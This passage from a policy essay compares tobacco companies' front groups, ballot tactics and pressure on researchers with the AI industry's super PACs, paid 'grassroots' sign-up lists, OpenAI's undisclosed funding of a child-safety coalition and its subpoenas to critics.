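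A poll in the spring of 1993 found that 72 percent of voters supported the tax, but in November 1994, 60 percent voted against it. Young partly blames the legal battle. But the accusations may not have decided the result, because the companies also spent more than $5 million on the campaign, and Proposition 5 had lost a similar lead in 1978 without any complaints against officials.

The accounts from Colorado and the other states come from people who worked on ASSIST, and the National Cancer Institute (2020) describes them as subjective. White and colleagues did not try to measure whether the industry's campaign changed what ASSIST achieved. The campaign did not end the programme, which ran for eight years, one more than planned, and then became part of a permanent national programme at the CDC.

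### One researcher's grant

In 1994 the National Cancer Institute gave Stanton Glantz $598,686 over three years to study how state and local advocacy affected tobacco policy. One of the project's five parts compared the industry's donations to state legislators with the legislators' votes on tobacco.

*Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research* (Landman and Glantz, 2009) describes a draft Philip Morris plan called "Action Plan: Scientists", which named only one researcher, Glantz. The company proposed to question the use of public money for anti-tobacco research, place advertisements through third parties and approach allies on the committees that set agencies' budgets. It wanted to do this quietly because of "the danger of raising tobacco's profile on Capitol Hill".

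In March 1995 an advertisement in the *Washington Times* attacked the grant and asked readers to cut it out and mail it to their member of Congress. The sponsor was the "130/10 Club", which described itself as citizens who each gave $10 a month to expose government waste. The man who ran the club was also president of the American Smokers Alliance, which received at least $35,000 from Philip Morris in 1994 and 1995. A Philip Morris representative told *USA Today* that the company was not involved.

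That July, the House Appropriations Committee wrote in a report that it was "disturbed" by the study of campaign contributions. It said such research did not belong at the National Cancer Institute, but that it was not judging the project's merits. These reports are not laws, but agencies usually follow them. The House passed the budget bill in August, and a Philip Morris memo soon asked who would be "the industry's horse in the Senate".

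Glantz found out because the sister of one of his staff interned for a subcommittee member. Health charities and academics protested, and the American Cancer Society pressured the subcommittee's chairman, John Porter, in his home district. In April 1996 the National Cancer Institute told Congress that it had stopped paying for the part of the project about campaign contributions. It moved that money to the rest of the project, so Glantz kept the full grant. The American Cancer Society gave him $74,000 to finish the work on campaign contributions.

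Glantz co-wrote the main account of these events, and he and Landman sometimes claim too much. For example, they match Philip Morris's plan to actions industry consultants took in 1991 and 1992, before the company wrote it. But the companies' own memos about Congress clearly show that lobbyists for Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds worked together on the matter. One could reasonably argue that a cancer agency should not pay for research on political donations, but legislators were poorly placed to judge that argument because the research was about politicians who took the industry's money.

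### Where legitimate opposition ends

Officials who spend public money on changing the law should expect questions about it. In August 1992 three senators objected to ASSIST, arguing that once the government pays for one side of a debate, there is no longer a debate. An R.J. Reynolds memo from March contained almost the same sentence, but the argument is serious whoever wrote it. Some of the complaints also uncovered real but small violations. Advocates have themselves benefited from the compulsory disclosure of the companies' internal documents.

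The campaign against ASSIST differed from ordinary scrutiny because the companies wanted their accusations to do damage whether or not anyone had broken the law. Consultants for the Tobacco Institute listed activities in Washington State that they lacked the evidence to challenge legally, and recommended using them politically instead. Bob Kahn, who handled publicity for the tobacconist's complaint, wrote that he meant to "suggest abuse without actually claiming it". Another consultant, Bill Fritz, described the objective as a "chilling effect" on activists that would eventually shrink their programmes.

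The companies also coordinated the work and hid their part in it. All 17 states received requests from the same Maryland firm, which was working for Philip Morris. In 1993 Joshua Slavitt of Philip Morris had a colleague send information about Colorado's anti-tobacco groups to James Bennett, an economist who was writing a book against health charities. Slavitt told the colleague to leave off the return address and shred any cover note. Bennett later billed R.J. Reynolds $150,000 for work on the book, *CancerScam*, which attacked both ASSIST and Glantz.

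A health department could not refuse a records request because a cigarette company was behind it, and a law allowing such refusals would be a bad one. But reporters and legislators could have judged the accusations better if they had known who was paying. Purpose, coordination and concealment are also worth checking when a company uses the courts to get documents from its critics, as OpenAI has done by subpoenaing non-profits.

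It is hard to say how often such tactics succeed. Evans-Reeves and colleagues reviewed 64 publications about the intimidation of advocates and researchers by the tobacco, alcohol and food industries. Eight discussed records requests, ten discussed surveillance, and 14 discussed legal threats or lawsuits. These figures measure how often people wrote about a tactic, which may be very different from how often companies used it. Most of the targets who described their response said they had fought back, for example by exposing what had happened. People who quietly moved to other work after a complaint would be much less likely to appear in the review.

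## What blunted these tactics, and which are still in use?

Tobacco companies' political tactics became much less effective because journalists and advocates exposed who was paying for them, courts and election laws made the companies disclose it, and many governments agreed to keep the industry out of health policy. Companies that sell cigarettes, e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches still use several of these tactics. In New Zealand, the tactics may have helped to overturn a law meant to end smoking.

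### Naming the funders

In August 2010 the Alliance of Australian Retailers began a media campaign against plain packaging, a proposed law to remove brand designs from cigarette packs. The alliance claimed to represent the owners of corner stores, newsagents and service stations. Leaked documents soon showed that three tobacco companies had given it more than $5.4 million, and that a Philip Morris employee had regular input into how it was run. According to Tobacco Tactics, health groups publicised the funding under the slogan "Guess who's pulling the strings?" The supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths repudiated the campaign, and the national association of convenience stores withdrew from it. In 2012 Australia became the first country to adopt plain packaging.

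The leak cost the Alliance its best-known allies, though the law might have passed without it. But advocates can't rely on leaks. Nobody publicly connected Get Government Off Our Back with R.J. Reynolds until years after its rallies. Compulsory disclosure is more dependable. For example, California's election law required the committee behind Proposition 188 to carry Philip Morris's name.

The documents that American courts forced the companies to release also had effects abroad. Anna Gilmore, Rachel Barry and Alice Fabbri argue in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* that the documents helped start negotiations in 1996 on the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a World Health Organization (WHO) treaty. They also credit the documents with the treaty's Article 5.3, which requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests.

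### What Article 5.3 asks of governments

Article 5.3 is binding but short. In November 2008 the treaty's members adopted more detailed guidelines, according to WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*. These contain 34 recommendations, which governments should follow as far as national law allows. Many correspond to tactics the companies had used for decades. The table draws on WHO's *Guidelines for implementation* (2013), which also covers the treaty's Article 8 on second-hand smoke.

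| Tactic | What governments should do |
|---|---|
| Voluntary codes and agreements | Reject partnerships and unenforceable agreements, and any industry code offered in place of law |
| Youth smoking prevention programmes | Refuse to accept, support or endorse them |
| Offers to help draft laws | Decline them |
| Front groups and hired lobbyists | Warn officials and the public about them, and require them to register or disclose their role |
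| Political donations | Prohibit them or require full disclosure, as the constitution permits |
| Accommodation and ventilation | Make indoor workplaces and public places completely smoke-free (Article 8) |

The guidelines are especially strict about charity. They treat the industry's "socially responsible" activities as marketing and public relations, so governments should not endorse them or take part. Public bodies should accept no contributions from the industry, except money it owes under a legal settlement or a binding law or agreement. Governments should also stop companies from publicising their good works, except in reports required by law. Under these rules, West Virginia could not have taken the cigarette companies' money for Life Skills Training.

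Some international bodies have also distanced themselves from tobacco-funded organisations. The UN Global Compact, a United Nations programme on responsible business, separated from the ECLT Foundation, a tobacco-funded charity that works on child labour, according to a handbook from the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control (GGTC, 2025).

The rules seem to change how companies lobby more than whether they lobby. In *Implementing the World Health Organization*, a study of 17 Indian states, participants from two states said that open approaches to senior health officials had fallen or stopped after their state adopted an Article 5.3 policy. The industry then went to junior officials, sometimes through front groups. In one case, a representative asked a new municipal officer for a meeting with the staff who enforced the advertising rules. This is still an improvement, because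 junior officials usually have less power to change policy, but it shows why rules that cover only health ministries are not enough.

### Profit, the public interest and the case for consultation

Gilmore and colleagues think the reasoning behind Article 5.3 applies beyond tobacco, though people often assume it is a special rule for an unusually deadly product. They write that the conflict is between companies, which seek to maximise profit, and governments, which have a duty to act in the public interest, and that the product determines only how much harm follows if a government ignores the conflict. They therefore want similar protection against alcohol, ultra-processed food and gambling companies.

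The official guidelines only partly fit this argument, because their stated reason for being strict is that tobacco is addictive and lethal. The argument also needs a limit, since every company seeks profit and some profit from things governments want, as nicotine gum makers do when smokers try to quit. Gilmore and colleagues suggest a reasonable limit, which is to keep people with a financial interest in a product out of decisions that could affect its sales.

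That test applies to the industry's rivals as well. *Who's behind the anti-nicotine propaganda?*, published in October 2026 on the pro-nicotine website Clearing the Air, objects that drug companies fund groups campaigning for tighter restrictions on nicotine products. If profit is the problem, it is fair to ask about that funding too.

Excluding companies has drawbacks. They know how their products are made and sold, and they may be less likely to fight a rule they have accepted in advance. Gannon and colleagues report that e-cigarettes have divided public health experts over whether to exclude companies, and that some believe regulators can achieve nothing unless the companies take part.

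Gilmore and colleagues reply that a government should develop its policy without the companies but may consult them about carrying it out. Under the guidelines, officials may meet the industry only when strictly necessary for effective regulation, preferably in public. Officials can also require companies to report their production, market share, marketing costs and lobbying. This largely answers the worry about information, because officials who can demand sales figures don't have to offer influence in return.

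The reply is weaker on consent, because a company that had no say may go to court. In August 2023 the owners of several e-cigarette brands asked New Zealand's High Court to overturn new limits on nicotine. *An analysis of e-cigarette policy action, inaction and industry influence* reports that the judge dismissed the application later that year. A government can therefore regulate without companies' consent if its law is sound, though lawsuits can still cause delay. Policy is also hard to separate from implementation, because even a practical detail such as a start date can change whether a policy takes effect. Malaysia's government suspended its ban on small cigarette packs by deferring it.

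### Juul writes a law for San Francisco

In June 2019, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously to ban the sale of e-cigarettes that the FDA had not reviewed. At the time, it had reviewed none. Juul, based in the city, had more than 70 percent of the American e-cigarette market, and Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, owned 35 percent of Juul. Juul responded with a ballot initiative, Proposition C, and one of its vice presidents filed the petition, according to Ballotpedia's *Contributions for and against San Francisco Proposition C surpass $13 million*.

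The campaign was called "Yes on C: Stop Youth Vaping". The measure would have made shops scan customers' identity cards and limited how much each customer could buy, but it would also have repealed the city's ban. *Defeating JUUL's effort to rewrite San Francisco's E-cigarette regulations* (2021) reports that Juul wrote the measure and that future legislation would have needed the voters' approval. Health groups warned that the measure could also cancel a ban on flavoured products that voters had upheld the year before. Like Proposition 188, it was presented as a restriction but would have replaced stricter rules.

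This time voters could easily find out who was paying. Campaign filings listed Juul as the committee's only donor, with $15.65 million, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition C*. The Los Angeles Times' *Juul stops funding San Francisco vaping measure* (2019) put the total at nearly $19 million. The city's official summary warned that the measure might repeal the flavour ban, and Juul lost a court challenge to the wording.

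On 30 September, days after appointing a new chief executive, Juul stopped funding the campaign, which then closed. In November almost 82 percent of voters rejected the measure. They might have rejected it anyway, but because the campaign stopped five weeks before the vote, the result is weak evidence of how well its message worked. The measure's opponents also had money, raising $7.3 million, about nine-tenths of it from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York.

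Some people with no stake in Juul shared its objection to the city's ban. Steven Schroeder, a health professor at the University of California, San Francisco, called it "ludicrous" to ban e-cigarettes while allowing tobacco and cannabis. The *San Francisco Chronicle* also criticised the ban, but called Proposition C "by far the worst idea on this ballot". Voters could therefore think the ban went too far and still reject a replacement written by Juul.

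### Customers, dentists and a foundation

Juul also tried to organise its customers, much as R.J. Reynolds had organised smokers. In 2019 it launched a website, the Switch Network, where it encouraged them to sign petitions, contact officials and testify at hearings. A public affairs firm telephoned and emailed customers to sign them up. Tobacco Tactics classes this as astroturfing. If visitors could see that the site was Juul's, though, it was closer to ordinary lobbying, because the company was openly asking its customers for help.

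A European campaign from the same year is a clearer example. The European Union lets citizens, but not companies, propose laws through a formal initiative. In February 2019, Imperial Tobacco's head of EU corporate affairs helped launch an initiative called "Let's demand smarter vaping regulation!", which the rules allowed him to do as an individual. It sought to remove restrictions on e-cigarette advertising. Imperial gave the initiative €10,000 and promoted a website that described it as a "grassroots" campaign.

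Companies are also seeking professional allies for newer products such as nicotine pouches, which users hold between the lip and the gum. In August 2026, *Dentists and Other Medical Professionals Are Still Being Targeted*, by the anti-tobacco-industry group STOP, reported that companies were courting dentists and describing these products as "an opportunity for oral health". A dentist may sincerely prefer that patients use pouches instead of cigarettes, so patients would want to know whether a company had paid for the advice.

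Charitable funding has continued under a new name. Philip Morris International funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, now called Global Action to End Smoking. In 2023 the foundation said it would take no more tobacco money. STOP's *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it’s Shrinking* (2026) found that it received only $5,821 in new contributions in 2025 and still relied mainly on investment returns from the company's earlier payments. Its grant payments had more than halved since 2022. STOP suggests that researchers may be refusing its grants, but a foundation with almost no new income would have to cut back anyway.

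### New Zealand's repeal

New Zealand's 2022 law contained three measures that no other country had combined. It would have removed most of the nicotine from cigarettes, cut the number of shops selling them from about 6,000 to 600, and banned sales to anyone born in 2009 or later. Health Coalition Aotearoa's *HCA Nicotine Policy Brief* (2026) cites a modelling estimate that the measures would save more than 8,000 lives over 20 years.

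British American Tobacco and Imperial, the two largest tobacco companies in the country, opposed the law and supported shopkeepers who said it would ruin them. One campaign, Save Our Stores, presented itself as a community effort. Journalists exposed the companies' role in the opposition, and Parliament passed the law. But a new coalition government repealed all three measures in February 2024, before they took effect.

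*Looking back and planning ahead* (Hoek, Waa and colleagues, 2025) compared the companies' submissions with ministers' statements about the repeal. The companies and ministers both described the law as prohibition and predicted a larger black market. As health minister, Shane Reti cited shopkeepers' fear of crime when he defended the repeal, although he had once wanted to remove nicotine from cigarettes sooner than planned.

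The office of Casey Costello, the minister responsible for tobacco policy, sent health officials a paper that proposed legalising sales of oral nicotine and lowering taxes on nicotine products that do not burn. Costello could not say who had written it, and released it only when the Ombudsman required her to, with heavy redactions. In mid-2024 she cut the tax on heated tobacco.

Hoek and colleagues concede that this evidence is circumstantial. A politician who dislikes bans can arrive at the black-market argument without tobacco industry influence. The Cancer Society's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* found no tobacco donations in the public records, but found many connections between officials and the industry, including one between Costello and a lobby group that had received tobacco money.

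Better records might have settled the matter, but New Zealand has no register of lobbyists, and ministers' diaries omit chance encounters and their staff's meetings. Melissa-Jade Gregan studied the country's use of Article 5.3 through documents and 21 interviews. She found that New Zealand largely applied only one of the 34 recommendations, a register of industry meetings at the health ministry and Customs. She told Almeida (2026, *NZ falls short on protections against tobacco industry lobbying*) that some politicians she interviewed knew little about Article 5.3.

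New Zealand nevertheless ranked second in the world in 2023 for resisting tobacco industry interference. By 2025 it had fallen to 53rd. New Zealand applied so few of the rules that it probably owed its earlier rank to the ministers then in office, and lost it when they left. *Aotearoa plummets from 2nd to 53rd in Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (Shields, Ball and colleagues, 2025) lists the repeal among the reasons for the fall, so the ranking is not separate evidence that the industry caused the repeal. Costello objected that the index should have looked at smoking rates, but smoking rates don't measure industry interference.

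The argument over smuggling continued in 2026. A consultancy's report for the three main tobacco companies estimated that the illegal share of the market had grown from 27.2 to 33.5 percent. Farrar's *The tobacco black market in NZ in 2025* (2026) reports that a retailers' association cited this estimate. Even if the estimate is right, it does little to justify the repeal, because the illegal market grew without the measures that ministers had expected to encourage it. In July Costello proposed a review of tobacco tax. Researchers quoted in Health Coalition Aotearoa's *Health and Taxes* (2026) replied that smugglers could undercut any reduced price.

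Health Coalition Aotearoa's *Election 2026* (2026) reports that the Labour Party promised in August to bring back the ban on sales to the younger generation and reverse the tax cut on heated tobacco. The election did not settle whether this would happen. Reuters' *New Zealand's ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reported on 27 November that the governing parties would need the support of the centrist Opportunity Party to stay in power. Talks were still under way at the end of the month.

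### Do safer products change the companies' interests?

Supporters of the newer products argue that the usual view of the industry is out of date. Clearing the Air's *Tobacco Control Advocates* (2026) holds that cigarette companies had to start selling e-cigarettes and pouches because smokers were switching to them. On this view, campaigners who seek to restrict the newer products now protect cigarettes. Pouches and e-cigarettes expose users to far fewer toxic substances than smoke does, and a company that earned most of its money from these products might welcome a ban on cigarettes.

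The newer products may also lead to more users' groups that are genuine. Unlike many smokers, someone who quit cigarettes by vaping has a strong reason to defend the product without being paid. Such people can also disagree with cigarette makers, for example by supporting higher cigarette taxes. The guidelines cover anyone "working to further" the industry's interests, and an official who read that too broadly could shut out an independent group just because it agreed with a company. Officials should ask who pays for a group and who sets its agenda before deciding whether to hear it.

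New Zealand's law was a good test of whether the companies' interests had changed, because it restricted cigarettes but left e-cigarettes on sale. British American Tobacco opposed the law despite promising "a better tomorrow" without smoked tobacco. Philip Morris, which says it wants to "unsmoke the world", used a loophole to sell a new budget tobacco product in New Zealand. The companies may really have feared smugglers, but they were also defending cigarettes they still sold. A company that sold only e-cigarettes would have had more reason to support the law, though it would still have an interest in resisting limits on e-cigarettes, including those meant to protect teenagers.

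## Do AI companies use front groups and manufactured public support?

At least one AI company has used a front group. In 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, funded a child-safety coalition that asked other organisations for support without telling all of them who funded it. A non-profit with ties to AI investors spent at least $500,000 on advertisements to collect names, then presented the people on its list as "grassroots" advocates.

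American election law makes much of AI companies' other political spending easier to trace than the tobacco companies' payments were. The reasons for it are harder to establish, because researchers have no archive of AI companies' internal documents.

### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that AI investors and executives launched in August 2025. Super PACs are US political committees that must disclose their donors but may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, reported that the network planned to support friendly candidates in both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. The network wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws,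 which is a form of preemption.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online tracker of political spending by technology companies, lists the main donors to the Leading the Future network. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. The network also spends through two other committees, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Voters can't tell from either name that the money comes from the AI industry, but anyone can trace it through public filings.

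The public knows much less about Build American AI, the network's 501(c)(4), which does not have to name its donors. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* described it as an offshoot of Leading the Future when it launched, so the connection was never secret. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, said they would highlight "the opportunities AI creates for workers and communities" and challenge misinformation from "ideological groups".

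Filings show that Leading the Future had given the group $500,000 by the end of 2025. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* reported that the group had about $50 million in 2026. Outsiders cannot tell where most of that money came from, or whether any AI company contributed.

Many of the people involved had worked together before. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* found that Build American AI's leader, Nathan Leamer, had been a vice president of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm that Moffatt co-founded. Vlasto is also a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network. These careers help explain why the AI campaign resembles the earlier cryptocurrency campaign, but they are not evidence of anything improper, since consultants often work for several industries.

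### A supporter for a dollar

By early 2026 Build American AI was promoting its list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* checked Google's and Meta's public advertising records and found that, by the beginning of March, the group's sign-up advertisements had cost $500,000 to $600,000 and received 10 to 12 million views. If most of the names came from these advertisements, as seems likely, each name cost about a dollar. Leading the Future's leaders later said the list had close to a million names.

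People joined by entering their contact details to help the American AI industry "beat China" and "keep AI innovation and jobs here at home". Like the cards that the National Smokers Alliance collected in bars, these sign-ups are weak evidence of commitment. The list probably contains plenty of real people, so Brad Carson, who co-leads a rival group, went too far in dismissing it as "vaporware" (software that is announced but never delivered). But nobody has shown how many of them would call a legislator.

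Some may not have known what they were supporting. In one advertisement the group said that "Congress must act now", and in another it asked viewers to back President Trump's call for a national standard. Someone who wanted stricter rules for AI could have agreed with either. But the group has not published details of the standard it wants, and its template letter to legislators includes a request to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Philip Morris attracted signatures for Proposition 188 in a similar way.

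Build American AI has also reportedly paid influencers $5,000 a video. Viewers can discount a paid endorsement if they know about the payment, so it matters whether each video disclosed it.

A list like this can be useful even if its members do very little. Transformer compares it to Stand With Crypto, a non-profit created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The group graded candidates and organised supporters to contact Congress. Few supporters became effective organisers, but politicians found it harder to dismiss the industry's demands as those of a few executives, and reporters who doubted that many people voted on cryptocurrency had to mention the group's figures.

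Build American AI bought advertisements to find supporters, as campaigns of every kind do. But its claim of a grassroots movement was misleading because it didn't mention how it had found these people. This was a mild form of astroturfing.

### Data centres and the November elections

In 2026 Build American AI turned to data centres, which many communities were resisting. It planned to spend millions of dollars on advertising, research and "grassroots engagement", beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It argued that the country should build what it needs to lead in AI while protecting families and the environment. It also praised the approach of the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, who wants companies to pay for the infrastructure they use, which was a real concession to critics who feared higher electricity bills.

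The group also set up a super PAC, Building the Future, and told Axios that for now it was focusing on issues rather than particular races. By mid-October the new committee was running advertisements. It also helped pay for the network's largest general election effort, in which Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

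Leading the Future's most expensive race was a congressional primary in New York. In June it spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI models. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI developer Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally from his defeat.

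After that, both networks became more cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future put most of its general-election money into safe seats, where the money could gain a legislator's gratitude but not change the result. Fairshake had used the same approach for cryptocurrency. It claimed success in about 92 percent of its races, but *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it had won only ten of the 18 competitive ones.

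Most of the Republicans whom either network supported in close races lost in November, so Public First was being generous to its own side when it called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Democrats won control of Congress that night, and many of these candidates would probably have lost regardless of AI-related spending. Still, the results offer little evidence that spending could win the industry a friendly Congress. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

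The money can also influence legislation without changing an election result. A legislator who expects millions of dollars in hostile advertising may drop a bill before a vote. Shortly after Think Big began its advertisements against Bores in 2025, Transformer reported that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, was considering a weaker version of his bill. The advertisements may not have caused this, since technology companies were also lobbying her directly.

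### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI's child-safety coalition grew out of a dispute over chatbots in California. In 2025 Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, sponsored a bill to restrict the chatbots that children could use. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in October but signed a milder one by state senator Steve Padilla. Common Sense Media blamed the companies in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* and promised to continue.

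It then proposed a ballot initiative with similar provisions. In December OpenAI responded with its own initiative. The two sides merged their proposals in January 2026 as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, and OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote it. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that the company had spent about $3 million on lobbying in all of 2025.

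OpenAI also set up a political committee, the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), filed with the state that January, gives the committee's full name, which includes "sponsored by OpenAI". Anyone who looked up the filing could see who was behind the committee.

The child-safety groups that the coalition approached often could not tell that OpenAI was behind it. *The San Francisco Standard* reported on 1 April that OpenAI had provided all of the coalition's money. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which summarises the story, says that neither the outreach messages nor the coalition's website mentioned the company. According to the blog of the software company Mysterium VPN, which also relays the report, emails in February described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". The leader of one non-profit told the *Standard*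 that learning of OpenAI's role gave them "a very grimy feeling", and called the emails "pretty misleading". At least two groups withdrew. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, learned of the company's role before joining and declined.

OpenAI did not hide its involvement from everyone, having publicly announced its partnership with Common Sense in January. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* recounts that NBC Bay Area also covered the coalition, but reported that OpenAI was "joining forces" with it. A viewer would have thought that parents had started the coalition and that OpenAI had joined later.

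The coalition was a front group, because a single company created and funded it and did not make this clear to the people whose endorsements it wanted. Unlike the Beverly Hills Restaurant Association and similar tobacco groups, it had a partner with an independent record. Common Sense had fought OpenAI the year before and says it wrote the joint measure itself. The policies the coalition asked groups to endorse were also fairly uncontroversial. But a charity might agree with them all and still not want to lend its name to a company that families were suing over their children's deaths.

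California's naming rule was also less effective here than against Proposition 188. It put OpenAI's name in a state database, but people who received an email from a child-safety group were unlikely to check the database before replying.

### A milder law to displace a stricter one?

In this dispute, OpenAI's December initiative most closely resembles the tobacco companies' habit of offering a weak rule in place of a strong one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's initiative largely repeated the law Newsom had just signed, whereas Common Sense's contained new bans. Under the terms of both, whichever got more "yes" votes would prevail. Voters could therefore have approved both and ended up with only OpenAI's, which would have changed little. Critics called the move manipulative.

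The proposals changed a good deal over the following months.

| Proposal | Main terms |
|---|---|
| Common Sense's initiative (autumn 2025) | New bans on what AI systems children could use; no smartphones at school; families could sue |
| OpenAI's initiative (December 2025) | A procedure for users with suicidal thoughts; a reminder every three hours that the user is talking to AI |
| Joint measure (January 2026) | Age checks, parental controls and independent audits; no advertising aimed at children; enforcement by the state attorney general |
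| Law as signed (September 2026) | Age checks, parental controls and crisis support; limits on advertising to children; companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures against several kinds of harm |

In the joint measure, Common Sense gave up families' right to sue in return for audits and age checks, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026). Common Sense also dropped a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, though the measure still required safeguards against such material. Its founder, Jim Steyer, thought rival measures would only confuse voters. In its announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) called the joint measure the strongest of its kind in the country.

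Two other advocacy groups, CITED and Tech Oversight California, objected in a letter to legislators that the measure covered only "severe harms". They argued that this left out emotional distress and would shield companies from liability for children's mental health. John Bennett of CITED also complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without its former allies. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that Common Sense did not directly address the letter's objections.

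Bennett worried most that, if the measure passed, the legislature would need a two-thirds majority to change it. Juul's Proposition C in San Francisco had a similar feature. A high threshold protects a good law from lobbyists, but it also makes the law hard to update when the technology changes every few months. In March EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition that asked OpenAI to withdraw the initiative. The coalition wrote that at least seven families were suing the company over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and that "a company with this record does not get to write the rules".

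The measure never reached the voters. After Common Sense met with critics in February, it and OpenAI put the measure on hold and turned to the legislature. OpenAI endorsed the resulting bill on 31 August. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, wrote that the bill built on the company's work on the ballot measure. Newsom signed the bill on 10 September. Californians call it Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a teenager who took his own life after conversations with ChatGPT.

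California's new law is much stricter than OpenAI's December initiative, so if OpenAI had hoped to keep the state's rules as they were, it failed. It may still have obtained a milder law than the legislature would otherwise have passed. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes tense negotiations that also involved Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, though Forlini could not find out which points were in dispute. Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the law because it does not allow users under 18.

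Tobacco companies that offered accommodation or a voluntary code usually kept fighting stricter rules. OpenAI's initiative also began as a milder alternative, but the company eventually supported a law that makes it liable for harm. Attempts to enforce or amend that law will make it clearer whether OpenAI changed its mind or made a tactical retreat.

### Who speaks for OpenAI?

In June 2026, two months after the *Standard* exposed the coalition's funding, OpenAI published *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The statement says that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI" and that the company has given nothing to super PACs. It describes Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future as personal and says that OpenAI neither directs the network nor has "visibility into" its operations. It also urges groups that campaign on AI to be honest about whom they represent and to avoid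 "tactics like astroturfing".

OpenAI's later conduct gives some support to its claim that it is independent of Leading the Future. In 2025 both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz favoured a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. A year later Leading the Future was still trying to override such laws, while OpenAI was helping California to write one. If OpenAI had controlled Leading the Future, it would have had little reason to let that effort continue. But $25 million from a company's president and his wife has much the same effect on an election as $25 million from the company, and candidates may not distinguish between the two.

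The statement is less convincing about OpenAI's own campaigning. In it, OpenAI says it has not donated to "political candidates or campaigns", but does not mention the child-safety coalition. A ballot measure is also a political campaign, though OpenAI may have meant only campaigns for office. The coalition's emails also did not meet the standard of honesty that OpenAI now recommends to others.

### Investors, universities and building workers

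Restaurant owners who opposed smoking bans had their own reasons, and so do many of the AI companies' allies. Small start-ups have a reasonable case for a single national law, because a firm with ten employees cannot pay for the lawyers a large company uses to comply with the rules of 50 states. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in many of these start-ups. But Leading the Future's donors also include investors in OpenAI, so the network shouldn't be seen as representing only small companies.

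Universities have also joined the industry's side, though less directly. IBM and Meta founded the AI Alliance in 2023 to promote open AI research, and its members include Cornell and New York University as well as technology companies. In late 2025 the Alliance advertised on Facebook and Instagram against New York's RAISE Act, arguing that it would hold back job growth. The campaign cost roughly $20,000, far less than Leading the Future's. A university could sensibly join to share software and research, and its membership does not show that it approved the advertisements. But a legislator who looked up the sponsor would have found respected New York institutions among its members.

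Construction unions support data centres because building them gives their members work, and they would want that work even if AI companies had never contacted them. That makes them third-party allies rather than front groups, though their claims about jobs still need checking.

### Subpoenas to critics

OpenAI has also pressured its critics through the courts. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left the company, sued to stop it from converting to a more commercial structure. In 2025 OpenAI used that case to subpoena several non-profits that had criticised the conversion. One was Encode, a small group that had campaigned for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, wrote in October that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home. He said it asked for his private messages about the bill, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate opponents.

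Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether Musk was coordinating them. That was a fair question for an organisation that had chosen to take part in the case, and Encode answered that Musk did not fund it. But Kwon's reason explains a request for financial records much better than a request for messages about a safety bill. It also explains less well why OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a watchdog group that had taken no part in the lawsuit.

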